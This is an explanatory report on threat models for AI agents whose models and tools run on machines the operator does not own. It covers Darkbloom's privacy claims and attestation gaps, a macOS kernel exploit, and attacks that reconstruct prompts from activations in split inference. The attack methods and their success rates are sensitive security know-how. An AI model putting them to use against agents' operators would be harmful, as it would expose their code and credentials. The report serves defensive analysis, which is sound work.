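# Threat models for AI agents whose inference and tools run on machines the operator does not own

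## The parts of an agent and who owns the machines they run on

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model by itself only produces text. Tools such as a shell, a web browser or a database connection turn some of that text into actions, so an agent can read a company's source code, change it, run the tests and publish the result. Security researchers have written many threat models for agents because agents act on what they read and often hold passwords. A threat model describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, and which parts of the system the defender trusts.

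The usual threat models assume that the computers are trustworthy and that the attacker is an outsider who, for example, writes a malicious web page or publishes a plugin with a hidden payload. This is reasonable when an agent runs on machines its deployers control, but it fits poorly with several current products that spread an agent's work over office workstations, servers in a customer's building, or idle Macs and gaming PCs that belong to strangers. The owner of such a machine can read, alter or withhold what passes through it.

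The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. The *machine owner* is whoever physically possesses, or has administrator rights over, a computer that does part of the agent's work. Companies that rent out idle machines often call the machine's owner the "operator", so their security claims are easy to misread.

### The loop

The core of an agent is an ordinary program called the agent runtime. It first assembles the context: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions, and a record of the task so far. It sends this text to an inference host, a machine that runs all or part of the language model, and the model replies. The reply may be an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, for example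 to run the test suite in the shell. The runtime sends the call to a tool host, the machine that executes it, then adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

Two features of this loop matter when other people own the machines. In the OpenAI-style chat interface, which most of the products below accept, the server does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the runtime sends the full context every time. A file that the agent opened on its third turn is sent again on every later turn. If a different machine serves each turn, each owner still receives the accumulated record up to that point, including any secrets in it. The second feature is that a tool call is only text, and nothing in it proves that the model wrote it.

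*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an agent that people direct through chat messages, divides an agent's work into initialization, input, inference, decision and execution stages. In the decision stage, the agent selects a tool and fills in its arguments. This happens inside the model's reply, so whoever controls the inference host controls the decision stage as well as the inference stage.

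Each part can run on a different machine. The runtime may be on a laptop while the model runs in a data centre, on a colleague's workstation or on a stranger's Mac. The tools may run on the same machine as the runtime or on a third machine that has the right software. There may also be an intermediary, such as a router that receives model requests in plain text and forwards them to a model provider, or a coordinator that matches requests to inference hosts and handles payment.

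### Whose machines

The mildest arrangement is a pool of workstations on one local network, which NVIDIA's open-source Personal AI Router (PAIR) can set up. Every machine runs the same software, with no central server, and a person joins two machines by typing a six-digit PIN. An agent then sends its requests to an address on its own computer, and PAIR forwards each whole request to one paired machine that has the right model. NVIDIA markets PAIR for homes, but PAIR also supports the RTX PRO cards found in office workstations. In an NVIDIA demonstration that the company calls unofficial, five subagents sorting a made-up household inbox took 18 minutes on one laptop and 8 minutes 48 seconds on three machines.

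According to NVIDIA's architecture notes, PAIR excludes machines that lack the requested model, puts a manually selected machine first if there is one, and ranks the rest by their pending jobs and GPU load. The choice does not depend on who owns a machine or how sensitive the request is. The application receives an ordinary reply that does not identify the machine that produced it, although a person can look that up in a list of jobs. PAIR encrypts traffic between machines, but the receiving machine decrypts the prompt because its inference engine has to read it. NVIDIA advises users in its documentation to pair only with machines they trust.

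Block, the payments company, has built something similar into Buzz, a workspace that people and agents share. Iroh's *Buzz* describes how a member can opt in to lend a computer, which then advertises the models it can serve. Other members' agents can use it through a local address, and their prompts don't pass through a central server. The same membership that lets someone read a channel also governs access to the shared machines. This is convenient but sets a low bar, because people seldom admit others to a chat group based on their fitness to handle a company's source code. Block acknowledges that the owner of the other machine can see the prompts and any data sent with them, and that the user has to trust the results. It says people should share with those they trust.

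Customer-owned servers differ in that the machine owner is usually a business partner. A vendor may deploy an agent inside a hospital or a factory, on hardware that the customer bought and administers. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* lists cost, data sovereignty, latency and the need to work while disconnected among the reasons. Both parties take on risk. The vendor's model weights sit on equipment that other people can physically open, and the customer has an agent with credentials working next to its data and sometimes its physical machinery. If the customer deploys the agent itself, it is both operator and machine owner, and the outside party at risk is the company that supplied the model. Microsoft recommends requiring proof of what such a machine is running before anyone releases weights, keys or data to it.

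Marketplaces for idle computers are another source of machines. Darkbloom, a research project of Eigen Labs, runs whole models on other people's Macs. Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* describes a coordinator that matches supply and demand, a program on each Mac that serves requests, an OpenAI-compatible interface for developers, and protections meant to stop the Mac's owner from reading prompts. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Evolving Edge, in Austin, has an open beta that distributes jobs with Ray, a framework common in data centres. The older Salad network, in Utah, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics processors active daily.

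It is less clear how FAR Labs, in Abu Dhabi, divides work among machines. Tom's Hardware describes a scheduler that splits a model across several machines and reassembles the partial outputs. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* describes a system that sends each request to the most suitable machine and handles large jobs that need a lot of memory separately. The two accounts could both be right if FAR Labs splits only the models that are too big for one computer, but that is a guess. The company had not launched its platform as of early September 2026.

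Splitting one model among strangers' computers goes back to Petals, which researchers from the BigScience collaboration released in 2022. A large language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of vectors and passes a new list to the next. Petals let volunteers each load a few consecutive layers of a model such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, too many for any home graphics card to hold. The user's computer turned the text into vectors and sent them to a volunteer, whose machine ran its layers and passed on the resulting vectors, called activations. No volunteer received the prompt as text, though this does not necessarily keep the prompt private.

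Administrator rights and physical possession often go together, but they confer different powers. On an ordinarily configured computer, an administrator can remotely read the memory of any running program, replace the software and edit the logs. Someone with physical possession of the computer can unplug it, remove the disk, boot it from a different operating system or attach probes to the circuit board. In an office, the IT department may have administrator rights while an employee has the computer, and for the agent's purposes both are owners.

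| Arrangement | Physical possession | Administrator rights | What reaches the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled workstations (PAIR, Buzz) | Colleague, housemate or community member | The same person, or the employer's IT staff | Full prompts and replies |
| Customer-owned server | The customer | The customer's IT staff or contractors | Prompts, replies and model weights, often credentials and business data |
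| Whole model on a rented idle machine (Darkbloom, Salad) | A stranger | The same stranger | Full prompts and replies, unless the network's protections hold |
| One model split among machines (Petals) | Several strangers | Each stranger, over one machine | Activations |

### What it costs and what it pays

Darkbloom advertises its service at half the usual price. Its *The compute grid powered by people* lists Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, an open model, at $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against a typical output price of $1.55 elsewhere. The comparison is careless in places. For one version of Gemma 4 26B, it lists $0.25 against $0.90 and calls that "50% lower", though it is about 72% lower, and Darkbloom's *Cost-efficient private AI inference* lists the same model at $0.165 against $0.33. Half price is still a reasonable estimate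 for the Qwen model.

Using Darkbloom saves little money on a single agent. Suppose a coding agent makes a hundred requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens of context, and writes a total of half a million tokens in reply. At Darkbloom's Qwen prices, ignoring any discount for repeated text, the input costs $0.80 a day and the output about $0.38. If the usual price is double, the operator saves a little over a dollar a day. That would add up to a significant amount for a firm with thousands of agents. A firm with one agent might have other reasons to use a service like this, such as a shortage of graphics processors or a dislike of large providers.

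Darkbloom's calculator projects earnings of $204.89 a month for the owner of a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory that produces tokens 60% of the time. To earn that from output alone at $0.75 per million tokens, the laptop would have to generate about 273 million tokens a month, or about 175 per second for more than fourteen hours a day. Payment for input tokens and a base reward for staying online reduce the required output somewhat, but the projection still depends on steady demand, as Darkbloom concedes. Owners keep all the revenue during the public alpha, though Eigen Labs has elsewhere said their share is 95%.

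At the end of October 2026, Darkbloom warned its members to expect lower earnings, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* put them at $1.23 a day. If that is the figure for one machine, it comes to about $37 a month, less than a fifth of the calculator's projection. Competition drove the decline. The price of a million Anthropic tokens fell from $2.65 in May to $0.62 in October, and Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, said that output per NVIDIA cluster had risen about twentyfold in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the big labs had cut prices, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and that customers were moving towards cheaper and simpler models. The Anthropic figure is presumably an average over input and output, so it is not directly comparable with Darkbloom's $0.75 for output, but it suggests that inference on a stranger's laptop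 may no longer be cheaper.

Figures for the other marketplaces are too unreliable to support conclusions. Europa Press' *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026) reports that FAR Labs estimates owners' income at $4.41 a month, whereas Tom's Hardware described it as "something close to minimum wage". These can't both be right, and "a month" may be an error for a shorter period.

### The assumption that breaks

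Deng and colleagues state the standard assumption more openly than most. Their trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly and honestly for a security guarantee to hold, contains the agent's core program, the hardware, the host operating system, the standard cryptographic tools, the model's weights and "the LLM inference infrastructure". They also assume that no attacker can see the model's hidden states while it runs, and they exclude hardware side-channel attacks and network flooding.

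This is sensible for someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop and buys the model from a large provider. It lets Deng and colleagues concentrate on poisoned plugins and malicious web pages, which are the main threats to such a person. The same list fits a rented Mac less well. A stranger owns the hardware and operating system, and the inference infrastructure is a program the stranger installed. If the model is split across machines, they send each other its hidden states. The owner can also stop the agent by closing the lid, without having to flood the network.

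Anyone who calls a commercial model over the internet also depends on computers they do not own, so running an agent on strangers' machines differs only in degree. A large provider has a name, a contract, a legal department and a business that a scandal would hurt. The owner of an idle gaming PC offers none of these assurances, and the operator may never learn who that owner was. Commercial providers are not always trustworthy either. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited for somebody to use them. Somebody used them, and OpenRouter, a large router, disconnected three providers, all of them companies with customers to lose.

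### What there is to lose, and to whom

Security practitioners classify harms by which of three properties they violate. *Confidentiality* means that only those the operator has authorised can read the agent's data (prompts, source code, credentials and memory). *Integrity* means that replies and tool results come from a faithful computation and arrive unaltered. *Availability* means that the work gets done when the operator needs it.

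Integrity and availability mean something slightly different when the machine itself is suspect. Deng and colleagues treat integrity mainly as keeping the user's instructions separate from untrusted text, so that an agent doesn't mistake a web page's text for the user's instructions. That separation doesn't help if the host discards the model's reply and sends its own. Availability also changes, because an agent's task can depend on a single request. John Federico, who runs Evolving Edge, says that his network could lose 100 of its 250,000 machines and carry on, according to Europa Press. Even with the network still running, an agent halfway through moving a database could fail if its request is lost.

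Owners have different aims. A *curious owner* runs everything correctly but reads the data that passes through. This reading leaves no trace in the agent's behaviour, so Moore had to plant bait to detect it. The bait proved that prompts leaked, but Moore could not tell from it whether the provider had read them or had itself been broken into.

An *owner who cuts costs* wants more profit and has no interest in the prompts. FAR Labs pays owners by the number of tokens their graphics processors handle, and under any such scheme owners make more profit when tokens cost less to produce. The owner can swap in a smaller model, or a more heavily compressed copy of the right one, and bill for the original. The operator then gets worse answers, which is a loss of integrity even though nobody meant any harm. Falling earnings should make the swap more tempting, though that is an inference from the incentives.

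The *malicious owner* wants what the agent can reach, and may copy credentials, rewrite a tool call, or withhold a reply at a chosen moment. Many owners will never do this, but in a marketplace that assigns machines automatically, the operator has little say over which owner gets the job.

All of these powers pass to an *outsider who has taken over the machine*. Even when the owner is honest, the agent's security therefore depends on the owner's passwords and habits, which are often weak on a home gaming PC. Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw* describes a weakness through which a single web page could hijack a local model server. An attacker could leave a hidden instruction on the server that applied to every later conversation, and the agent's own software would not show it.

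The last attacker is the *fellow tenant*, who has a legitimate account on the same machine or in the same pool. Deng and colleagues include a version of this attacker, an authorised user who tries to break out of an isolated session and reach other people's memory. In a pool such as PAIR, one paired machine can also operate the inference engine on another and see what jobs are running across the group. A computer that has never paired but is on the same network can still read each machine's name, hardware and workload.

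### A coding agent on two borrowed machines

Suppose a small software firm uses a coding agent that takes bug reports, fixes the code in a private repository, runs the tests and releases the new version. For the last step, the agent has a deployment token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it publish code to the firm's live servers.

The firm keeps the agent runtime on its own server. The model runs on a rented Mac that the firm reaches through a coordinator, and the firm has never met the Mac's owner. The shell runs on an office workstation because the build tools are there. That workstation also holds the token and a copy of the repository, and an employee with administrator rights sits at it all day.

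When a bug report comes in, the runtime sends it to the Mac along with the standing instructions, and the Mac replies with a tool call to open a file. The runtime passes the call to the workstation, gets the file's contents back, and sends everything to the Mac again. After a dozen turns, the Mac has received all the source code relevant to the bug, although it never connected to the repository.

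The token doesn't have to be sent to the Mac, because the model can call the deployment script and the script can read the token on the workstation. But if a deployment fails and the agent prints the shell's settings to find the cause, the token enters the context, and every later request sends it to the Mac. Even if that never happens, the Mac's owner can try to use the token without seeing it, by sending back a tool call that deploys something other than the fix. The employee at the workstation can get the token more easily, since it is in a file on a computer they log in to.

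## What a machine's owner can read when it runs the whole model

Encryption in transit, such as the TLS that protects ordinary websites, hides a prompt from the internet provider and anyone listening on the Wi-Fi. The inference host has to decrypt the prompt to run the model on it. The host splits the text into tokens, looks up a vector for each one and multiplies the vectors by the model's weights, which would produce nonsense if the text were still encrypted with TLS. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for a large language model.

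The owner of an ordinary machine hardly needs to attack anything to read the prompts it processes. Many inference servers have a setting that logs every prompt, and the owner can also put a small program in front of the model to copy whatever passes through. The owner can also read the memory directly, and Cohere's *Security Model*, which explains the model developer's encrypted hosting service, warns of the same exposure in conventional hosting. PAIR and Buzz leave this to trust between the people who share machines.

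Any system that tries to hide this data from the machine's owner still has to trust someone. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) describes a private chat system built so that neither the cloud provider nor the data centre's staff should ever see prompts, replies or activations. The design still requires trust in the user's own computer and the makers of the chips.

### What an agent's context gives away

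An agent's runtime automatically fills the context with whatever the task turns up, and usually nobody checks it before it is sent, whereas a person typing into a chat window chooses each sentence. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) calls this kind of context "the raw data of your life". Its example is an assistant that can book a birthday party because it already knows who is coming and what cake they like.

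A coding agent's context is less personal, but a thief could do more with it. It contains whole source files, even when the bug is in one line, including comments and the addresses of internal servers. It also contains tool results, which can be rows from a customer database or a long error log. Some commands print keys as a side effect, as in the earlier example of the shell's settings, and the URL the agent uses to download a repository can contain a password. In its deployment guide for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic suggests that high-security deployments keep credentials outside the boundary around the agent, but this helps only if no command prints them.

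An agent's memory can expose its earlier work to the owner. If the runtime adds notes from earlier sessions to each request, an owner who serves only one request in December may learn about work the agent did for a different team in October.

The host also generates the replies, including any reasoning that the runtime hides from the user. When an agent is fixing a security hole, that reasoning will probably explain the hole, and the host's owner can read it before the firm releases the fix. The material may remain on the host after the reply is finished, because inference servers commonly keep intermediate results in memory to speed up the next turn of the same conversation.

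### Weights and system prompts on a customer's server

A vendor that installs its own model on a customer's server, such as a hospital's, is also exposed. It can encrypt the weights on disk, but the processor needs both the weights and the prompt in readable form. An administrator who can read the memory can therefore copy the model. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which Darkbloom lists at 22 GB, fits on a USB stick. Whoever has the copy can run it without paying and test attacks on it in private, and the vendor cannot take it back. If the vendor trained the model on another customer's records, the copy may also reproduce parts of them.

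The system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions, is even easier to take because it arrives as text with every request. It might contain the refund limit below which an agent approves a claim without review, which would help anyone planning false claims. Keeping the agent runtime on the vendor's servers doesn't protect the prompt if the model runs on the customer's.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* separates protecting users' data from protecting the model. It proposes a trusted execution environment (TEE) for both, a processor feature that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Some systems protect only the data. Umbra's *Threat model*, which covers a Mac network much like Darkbloom, states that weights are not secret because Umbra's Macs run only public models. Darkbloom also serves open models, so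 neither design helps a vendor with a private model.

### How Darkbloom tries to shut the owner out

Darkbloom is a useful test because its developers set out to stop a Mac's owner from reading prompts on a machine the owner administers and keeps at home. A request goes from the application to the coordinator, and then to a Mac.

TLS protects the request by default on the first hop. An application can also seal the request's contents with the coordinator's published public key, and the coordinator then seals the reply. This hides the text from any proxy that could see inside the TLS connection, though the coordinator can still read it. Darkbloom's own web chat seals its requests, but according to Darkbloom's *Settings*, this does not affect calls made with an API key. Agents normally use API keys, so an agent's operator has to program the sealing separately.

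According to Darkbloom's current documentation, the coordinator decrypts the request in memory to route and bill for it. The coordinator runs on Google's cloud in a confidential virtual machine, a rented server whose memory the processor encrypts. This should stop Google's staff from reading prompts, but not Eigen Labs, which writes the program that runs inside. Darkbloom says the coordinator logs the account, the model, the token counts and the chosen Mac, but no prompt text. An outsider can't verify this unless the coordinator can offer attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running.

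A contributor on GitHub looked for the coordinator's attestation and found none. The obvious address returned a "not found" error, whereas three comparable services, Tinfoil, Phala and NEAR, publish theirs. The contributor also noticed that a diagram in Darkbloom's technical paper puts the coordinator on Intel's confidential hardware, while comments in the code refer to AMD's. At the time, Eigen's hosting platform carried a warning that users still had to trust the developer. The hardware mismatch may only mean that the diagram is outdated. The missing attestation matters more because every prompt passes through the coordinator in readable form.

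For the second hop, the coordinator encrypts the request again with the chosen Mac's key. It selects only Macs that have registered a key, and if a Mac returns any part of a reply unencrypted, the coordinator marks that Mac as untrusted and the request fails. An owner who records the traffic on the home network gets only encrypted data. The provider program on the Mac decrypts the prompt because it needs the plain text to run the model.

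Darkbloom's early design also relied on the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips that creates private keys and never releases them. This stops somebody from copying one Mac's identity to another computer, but it does not hide the prompt. Darkbloom's early documentation places the key that decrypts requests in the provider program, and Darkbloom describes the Enclave's key as a separate key of a different type that signs statements about the machine. Anyone who can read the program's memory should therefore find both the decryption key and the prompt there. However, Darkbloom claims on its front page that only a hardware-bound key can decrypt a request, and AI Beat's *Darkbloom distributed inference* (2026), written around the launch, repeats the claim.

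The rest of the defence comes from macOS. When the provider program starts, it has the kernel, the core of the operating system, block debuggers from then on, even for an administrator. A debugger would otherwise let the owner pause the program and inspect its memory. Commenters on Hacker News spotted a brief gap between the program's start and this block. No prompt is in memory yet, but an owner could try to tamper with the program during the gap and wait for prompts to arrive.

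Hardened Runtime, a protection that developers can switch on when they sign a Mac program, should close the gap because it applies as soon as the program starts. It blocks other programs from reading the provider's memory or inserting code into it. Darkbloom also disables core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that a system may save after a crash, so that an owner cannot crash the program and read the file. None of this stops an owner from running a modified version of the provider software that saves every prompt.

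System Integrity Protection (SIP) keeps the other protections in place. It prevents even an administrator from changing macOS's own files or loading unsigned extensions into the kernel. An owner can turn SIP off only by rebooting, which ends the provider program. Darkbloom's technical paper therefore argues that SIP, once checked, must stay on for as long as the program runs. Darkbloom acknowledges that an administrator can read the program's memory if SIP is off to begin with.

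The paper also describes an optional layer that uses the chip's virtualisation hardware to isolate the program's memory. Darkbloom advertises this isolation, but the current documentation does not list it among the protections for the provider program.

### How the coordinator checks a Mac

These protections are only useful if the coordinator can tell a locked-down Mac from one whose owner has tampered with it. In the design Darkbloom launched in April 2026, the provider program sent the coordinator a hash of itself (a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes) in a message signed with the Enclave's key. A device-management service outside the program checked that SIP was on, and a certificate from Apple confirmed that the Mac was genuine. The coordinator repeated its challenge every five minutes.

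A serious objection in the Hacker News discussion that month was that the program computed its own hash, so a modified program could send the hash of the original. Apple's certificate showed that the hardware was real but did not tie the signing key to an unmodified copy of Darkbloom's software. Darkbloom's paper proposed making that link through Apple's push-notification service, but a commenter who knew the field well read the argument carefully and couldn't follow it. The same commenter said that a service called App Attest provided the link on iPhones, but that Apple had never brought it to the Mac.

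Darkbloom says that on macOS 27 or later, Apple now vouches for a key that the signed provider app holds on that particular Mac, and that Darkbloom's coordinator accepts only approved versions of the app. This appears to answer the objection that hashes are self-reported, at least for newly admitted machines. Macs that Darkbloom verified before the change may keep their old authorisation. The operator can see from the reply which method admitted the Mac, but by then the Mac has already received the prompt.

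The change may have weakened the check on SIP. Darkbloom no longer uses the outside device-management service, and its public record lists SIP status as signed by the provider itself. A Mac with SIP off might therefore be able to report that it is on. Whether this works depends on how strictly Apple's service treats such Macs, and an independent test would be valuable.

Darkbloom also acknowledges that attestation does not show that the Mac ran the right computation or guarantee that it wipes its memory afterwards.

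### When the kernel has a flaw

The kernel enforces Hardened Runtime, SIP and the refusal of debuggers. An owner who can write to the kernel's memory can get around them, even when the software is genuine and the attestation is valid.

Calif's *First public kernel memory corruption* makes this less hypothetical. It describes how the small security company broke into macOS 26.4.1 on Apple's M5 chip in May 2026, despite a hardware defence that Apple had spent five years building. The team found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The exploit gives an ordinary user administrator rights, which a Mac's owner already has. It could still be useful to an owner because it corrupts kernel memory, which SIP is supposed to put out of an administrator's reach.

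*Calif MIE, Part I* describes a follow-up challenge closer to what such an owner needs. The aim is to use the same bug to read and write kernel memory on macOS 26.5.2, with SIP and every other protection switched on. A Mac triggers the bug when it connects to a malicious file server. An outside attacker has to lure somebody into connecting, but the Mac's owner can set up the server themselves.

Apple fixes such bugs once it knows of them, and a flaw in macOS 26 may not exist in macOS 27. An owner would need a bug that still works on a macOS version Darkbloom accepts, which is probably beyond most people who rent out a laptop for a little money. But exploits get shared, and Calif expects AI systems to find more bugs that can defeat this kind of defence.

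Umbra lists unpatched kernel flaws among the attacks that its design does not cover. Darkbloom's early documentation was less careful, naming physical probing of the memory chips as the only attack left. It added that Apple accepts the same risk for Private Cloud Compute, its system for running Siri's larger models on Apple's own servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple designed the system because it thought the usual cloud security model was inadequate. The comparison makes Darkbloom look safer than it is, because an attacker would first have to get into Apple's data centre, whereas a Darkbloom provider has the Mac on a desk.

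### What Darkbloom has claimed

Darkbloom's pages describe its privacy in incompatible ways. Several are undated, but the product stage or macOS version they mention indicates their rough order.

| Stage | Source | Can the coordinator read prompts? | Can the Mac's owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2026 | AI Beat, reporting the claims | No, it forwards encrypted text | No, "technically impossible" |
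| Research preview | Eigen Labs' announcement | It is "part of the trusted routing layer" | The program resists "common" ways of looking |
| Before App Attest | Darkbloom's early documentation | It encrypts each request again for the Mac | No, not through any software |
| Public alpha, from late May 2026 | Darkbloom's front page | No, it "routes traffic it cannot read" | No |
| After the move to App Attest | Darkbloom's current documentation | Yes, it decrypts them in memory | Harder, but not "cryptographically unable" |

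The company's claims don't seem to have become steadily more careful. Eigen Labs described the coordinator as trusted while Darkbloom was still a research preview, but the front page for the later public alpha contradicts this. A newer company site, Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people*, still claims that neither the coordinator nor the provider gets a usable view of a prompt. Even the early documentation undercuts its promise of end-to-end encryption, since the coordinator has to decrypt a request before encrypting it again with another key.

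The current documentation is the credible version because it matches what the GitHub contributor found in the code. It says that requests are not end-to-end encrypted between the user and the Mac. The marketing claim has spread further, though. Christopher (2026), in *Eigen's Darkbloom Turns Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network*, told readers of the crypto newsletter Bankless that Mac owners can't see the requests their machines answer. A footnote on the newer site limits the privacy guarantees to requests sent directly to Darkbloom, so they don't cover an agent that reaches Darkbloom through a router.

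Darkbloom has published its code and a technical paper setting out its threat model and security argument. No outside firm appears to have published an audit of either, and at launch the code repository carried a notice that the project was unaudited. The closest substitutes are the GitHub report and the Hacker News thread. Most of the thread is about earnings, but a few of its criticisms are specific enough to check. One reader unpacked the software and found that speech recognition ran in a separate Python server. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that inference happens inside a single hardened program, with no internal traffic for an owner to watch.

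### The coding agent's requests on the rented Mac

Suppose the Mac in the earlier example belongs to Darkbloom's network. The firm's runtime uses an API key, so unless somebody has written code to seal its requests, only TLS encrypts them. The coordinator decrypts every request. Eigen Labs could therefore read the firm's source code by changing the coordinator's software, and the firm would have no obvious way to notice.

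A merely curious owner will probably see nothing, which is an improvement on PAIR or Buzz. An owner with a working kernel exploit can see everything the Mac receives, and the firm does not choose which Mac handles a request. Christopher reports a peak of 250 Macs online in the month before the public alpha. Suppose one of 250 belongs to such an owner, and the coordinator picks a Mac at random for each of the agent's hundred daily requests. The chance that at least one request reaches that owner's Mac is then 1 − (249/250)^100, or about 33% a day.

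The coordinator also keeps digests of requests for what Darkbloom calls cache routing, presumably to send later turns of a task to a Mac that has already processed the earlier ones. If every task stays on one Mac and the firm runs ten tasks a day, the daily risk falls to about 4%, but the risk over twenty working days is about 55%. These figures make the simplifying assumptions that tasks are assigned at random and that there is one bad Mac. The true risk would be higher if only some of the Macs can run the firm's model, and zero if no owner has an exploit. Spreading a task over many Macs offers little protection because every request contains the full context.

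The income from running a machine honestly is unlikely to deter its owner from theft. Darkbloom's highest earner had made about $6 in thirty days when Christopher looked in May, and the firm's deployment token is worth much more. If the token ever enters the context, the firm should cancel it and issue a new one immediately.

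## Reconstructing prompts when a model is split across machines

A machine's owner may be able to reconstruct a prompt even if the machine runs only part of the model. A volunteer on Petals, for example, receives only long lists of numbers. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that this looks like obfuscation but leaves the prompt open to attack, and experiments since 2025 support the warning.

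### What each machine receives

In split inference, the operator's own computer (the client) turns the prompt into tokens and looks up each one in the model's embedding table. This gives one vector per token, and the client stacks the vectors into a matrix h₀ with one row for each token. The model's layers form consecutive groups M₁ to Mₙ, one group per worker. Each worker computes

hᵢ = Mᵢ(hᵢ₋₁)

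and passes the result on. At the end of the chain, multiplying hₙ by an output matrix gives a score for every possible next token. The client or the last worker picks a token from these scores, and the process repeats with that token added.

Every hᵢ has a row for every token, so a worker with a twentieth of the layers still receives a vector for each token of the prompt. In a chain of four strangers' machines, four people could try to reconstruct the prompt, compared with one if the operator rents a single Mac. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of inversion from a model's final layer, contrasts per-token vectors with systems that store one vector for a whole passage. Per-token vectors give an attacker more information, which can be worked through one position at a time.

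Recovering the prompt is easiest for the first worker if the client only looks up the token embeddings. An open model's embedding table is public, so the worker can match each row of h₀ to its token. In Petals, the client also runs a few of the first layers, according to *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025).

The model's reply is exposed to whoever runs the last layers. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a setup in which the server runs those layers and picks each new token, so its owner can read an agent's tool calls without any inversion. Moving the last layers to the client doesn't help much if the model is open, because the worker that runs the layers just before them can download the last layers and run them too.

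### Reconstruction as classification

The attack that Luo, Yu and Xiao developed starts from an observation about two sentences, "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat". They ran both through the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors at the position of "dog" and "cat" differed a lot. Those for the later words differed only slightly, even though each is computed from all the words before it. They write the vector at position i as

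eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the token at that position and the first term is much larger than the second. The vectors for "which", for example, form a cluster wherever the word appears, and the rest of the sentence only moves a vector around inside its cluster.

An attacker therefore only has to sort each vector into the right cluster, which is an ordinary classification problem. The attacker joins the network both as a worker and as a user, sends in some text, and records the vectors that arrive at the worker. The attacker then trains a small six-layer network on these pairs of tokens and vectors, and about 200 examples of each token are enough. The attacker needs no knowledge of the other machines' weights and passes on correct results throughout. The classifier decodes each vector separately, so a wrong word doesn't affect the words after it, as it could in earlier methods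 that wrote out the sentence in order.

Luo, Yu and Xiao tested attackers with different resources. The costs below are for attacking Phi-3.5, at the price Google then charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Attacker's resources | Tokens sent | Cost | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited queries and text similar to the victim's | 2.4 million | $3.00 | Above 90% at every layer tested |
| Unlimited queries but text of a different kind | 73 million | $91.44 | Mostly above 90%, but 81–86% at the end of the model on prompts with personal data |
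| Few queries and no text | 32,064 | $0.04 | 87–99.6% near the start, 40–57% midway, 13–33% at the end |

The wrong kind of training text weakens the attack because a classifier can't recognise tokens it has never seen. One trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of Wikipedia prompts from layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61% of prompts from a set of questions. About a quarter of the tokens in those questions were missing from its training text. The remedy was to generate 256 random sequences ending in each missing token, which is why this attack needs so many queries.

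The attacker with no text can send each token in the vocabulary just once, in random order. The attack then labels the victim's vectors that are clearly closest to one of these examples, trains a classifier on the enlarged set, and uses a separate language model to fill the gaps from the five nearest candidates. The paper's summary gives this attack's accuracy as "typically above 50%", which is fair for the early layers but too high for the late ones. Even with sixteen times as many queries, costing 64 cents, the attack recovered only 31–48% at the end of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2.

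Early layers leak more because the clusters start far apart. As a vector passes through the model, it takes in more of the context and moves towards a prediction of the next word. The clusters therefore spread and overlap, and measuring distances to a few examples fails. A well-trained classifier still works because the vectors have thousands of dimensions, and clusters that overlap in some of them may be separate in others.

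The tested models were small, ranging from BERT (335 million parameters) to Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion). Luo, Yu and Xiao saw similar clusters in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but did not attack it.

### When the attacker has the weights

Volunteer networks mostly run open models, so a worker can usually download the layers that come before its own. It can then guess a prompt, run the guess through those layers, and compare the result with the activations it received.

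Trying every possible prompt would take too long, but an attacker can search one token at a time because a language model's activation at position j depends only on the tokens up to j. After recovering the beginning of the prompt, the attacker can test each token in the vocabulary at the next position and keep the one whose activation is closest to the observed one. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that this would recover the prompt perfectly, though it takes tens of thousands of runs per token. Their practical attack first adjusts a set of continuous vectors until they produce roughly the observed activations. It then tests only the tokens near those vectors, plus some to which another language model assigns high probability.

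In a test on Llama-65B, divided among four participants, the last participant received activations after about three quarters of the layers had run and recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%. Private fine-tuning gave little protection. When the attacker knew the base model but not the small weight changes held by the other participants, accuracy was still 85.4%.

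Fan and Wang found that a much simpler search works when the client runs fewer layers. Their attack adjusts the vectors for the whole prompt together over 2,000 steps, then replaces each vector with the nearest token. With the model's first five blocks on the client, it recovered over 98% of prompt tokens from Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it took 7.2 minutes per prompt on one gaming graphics card.

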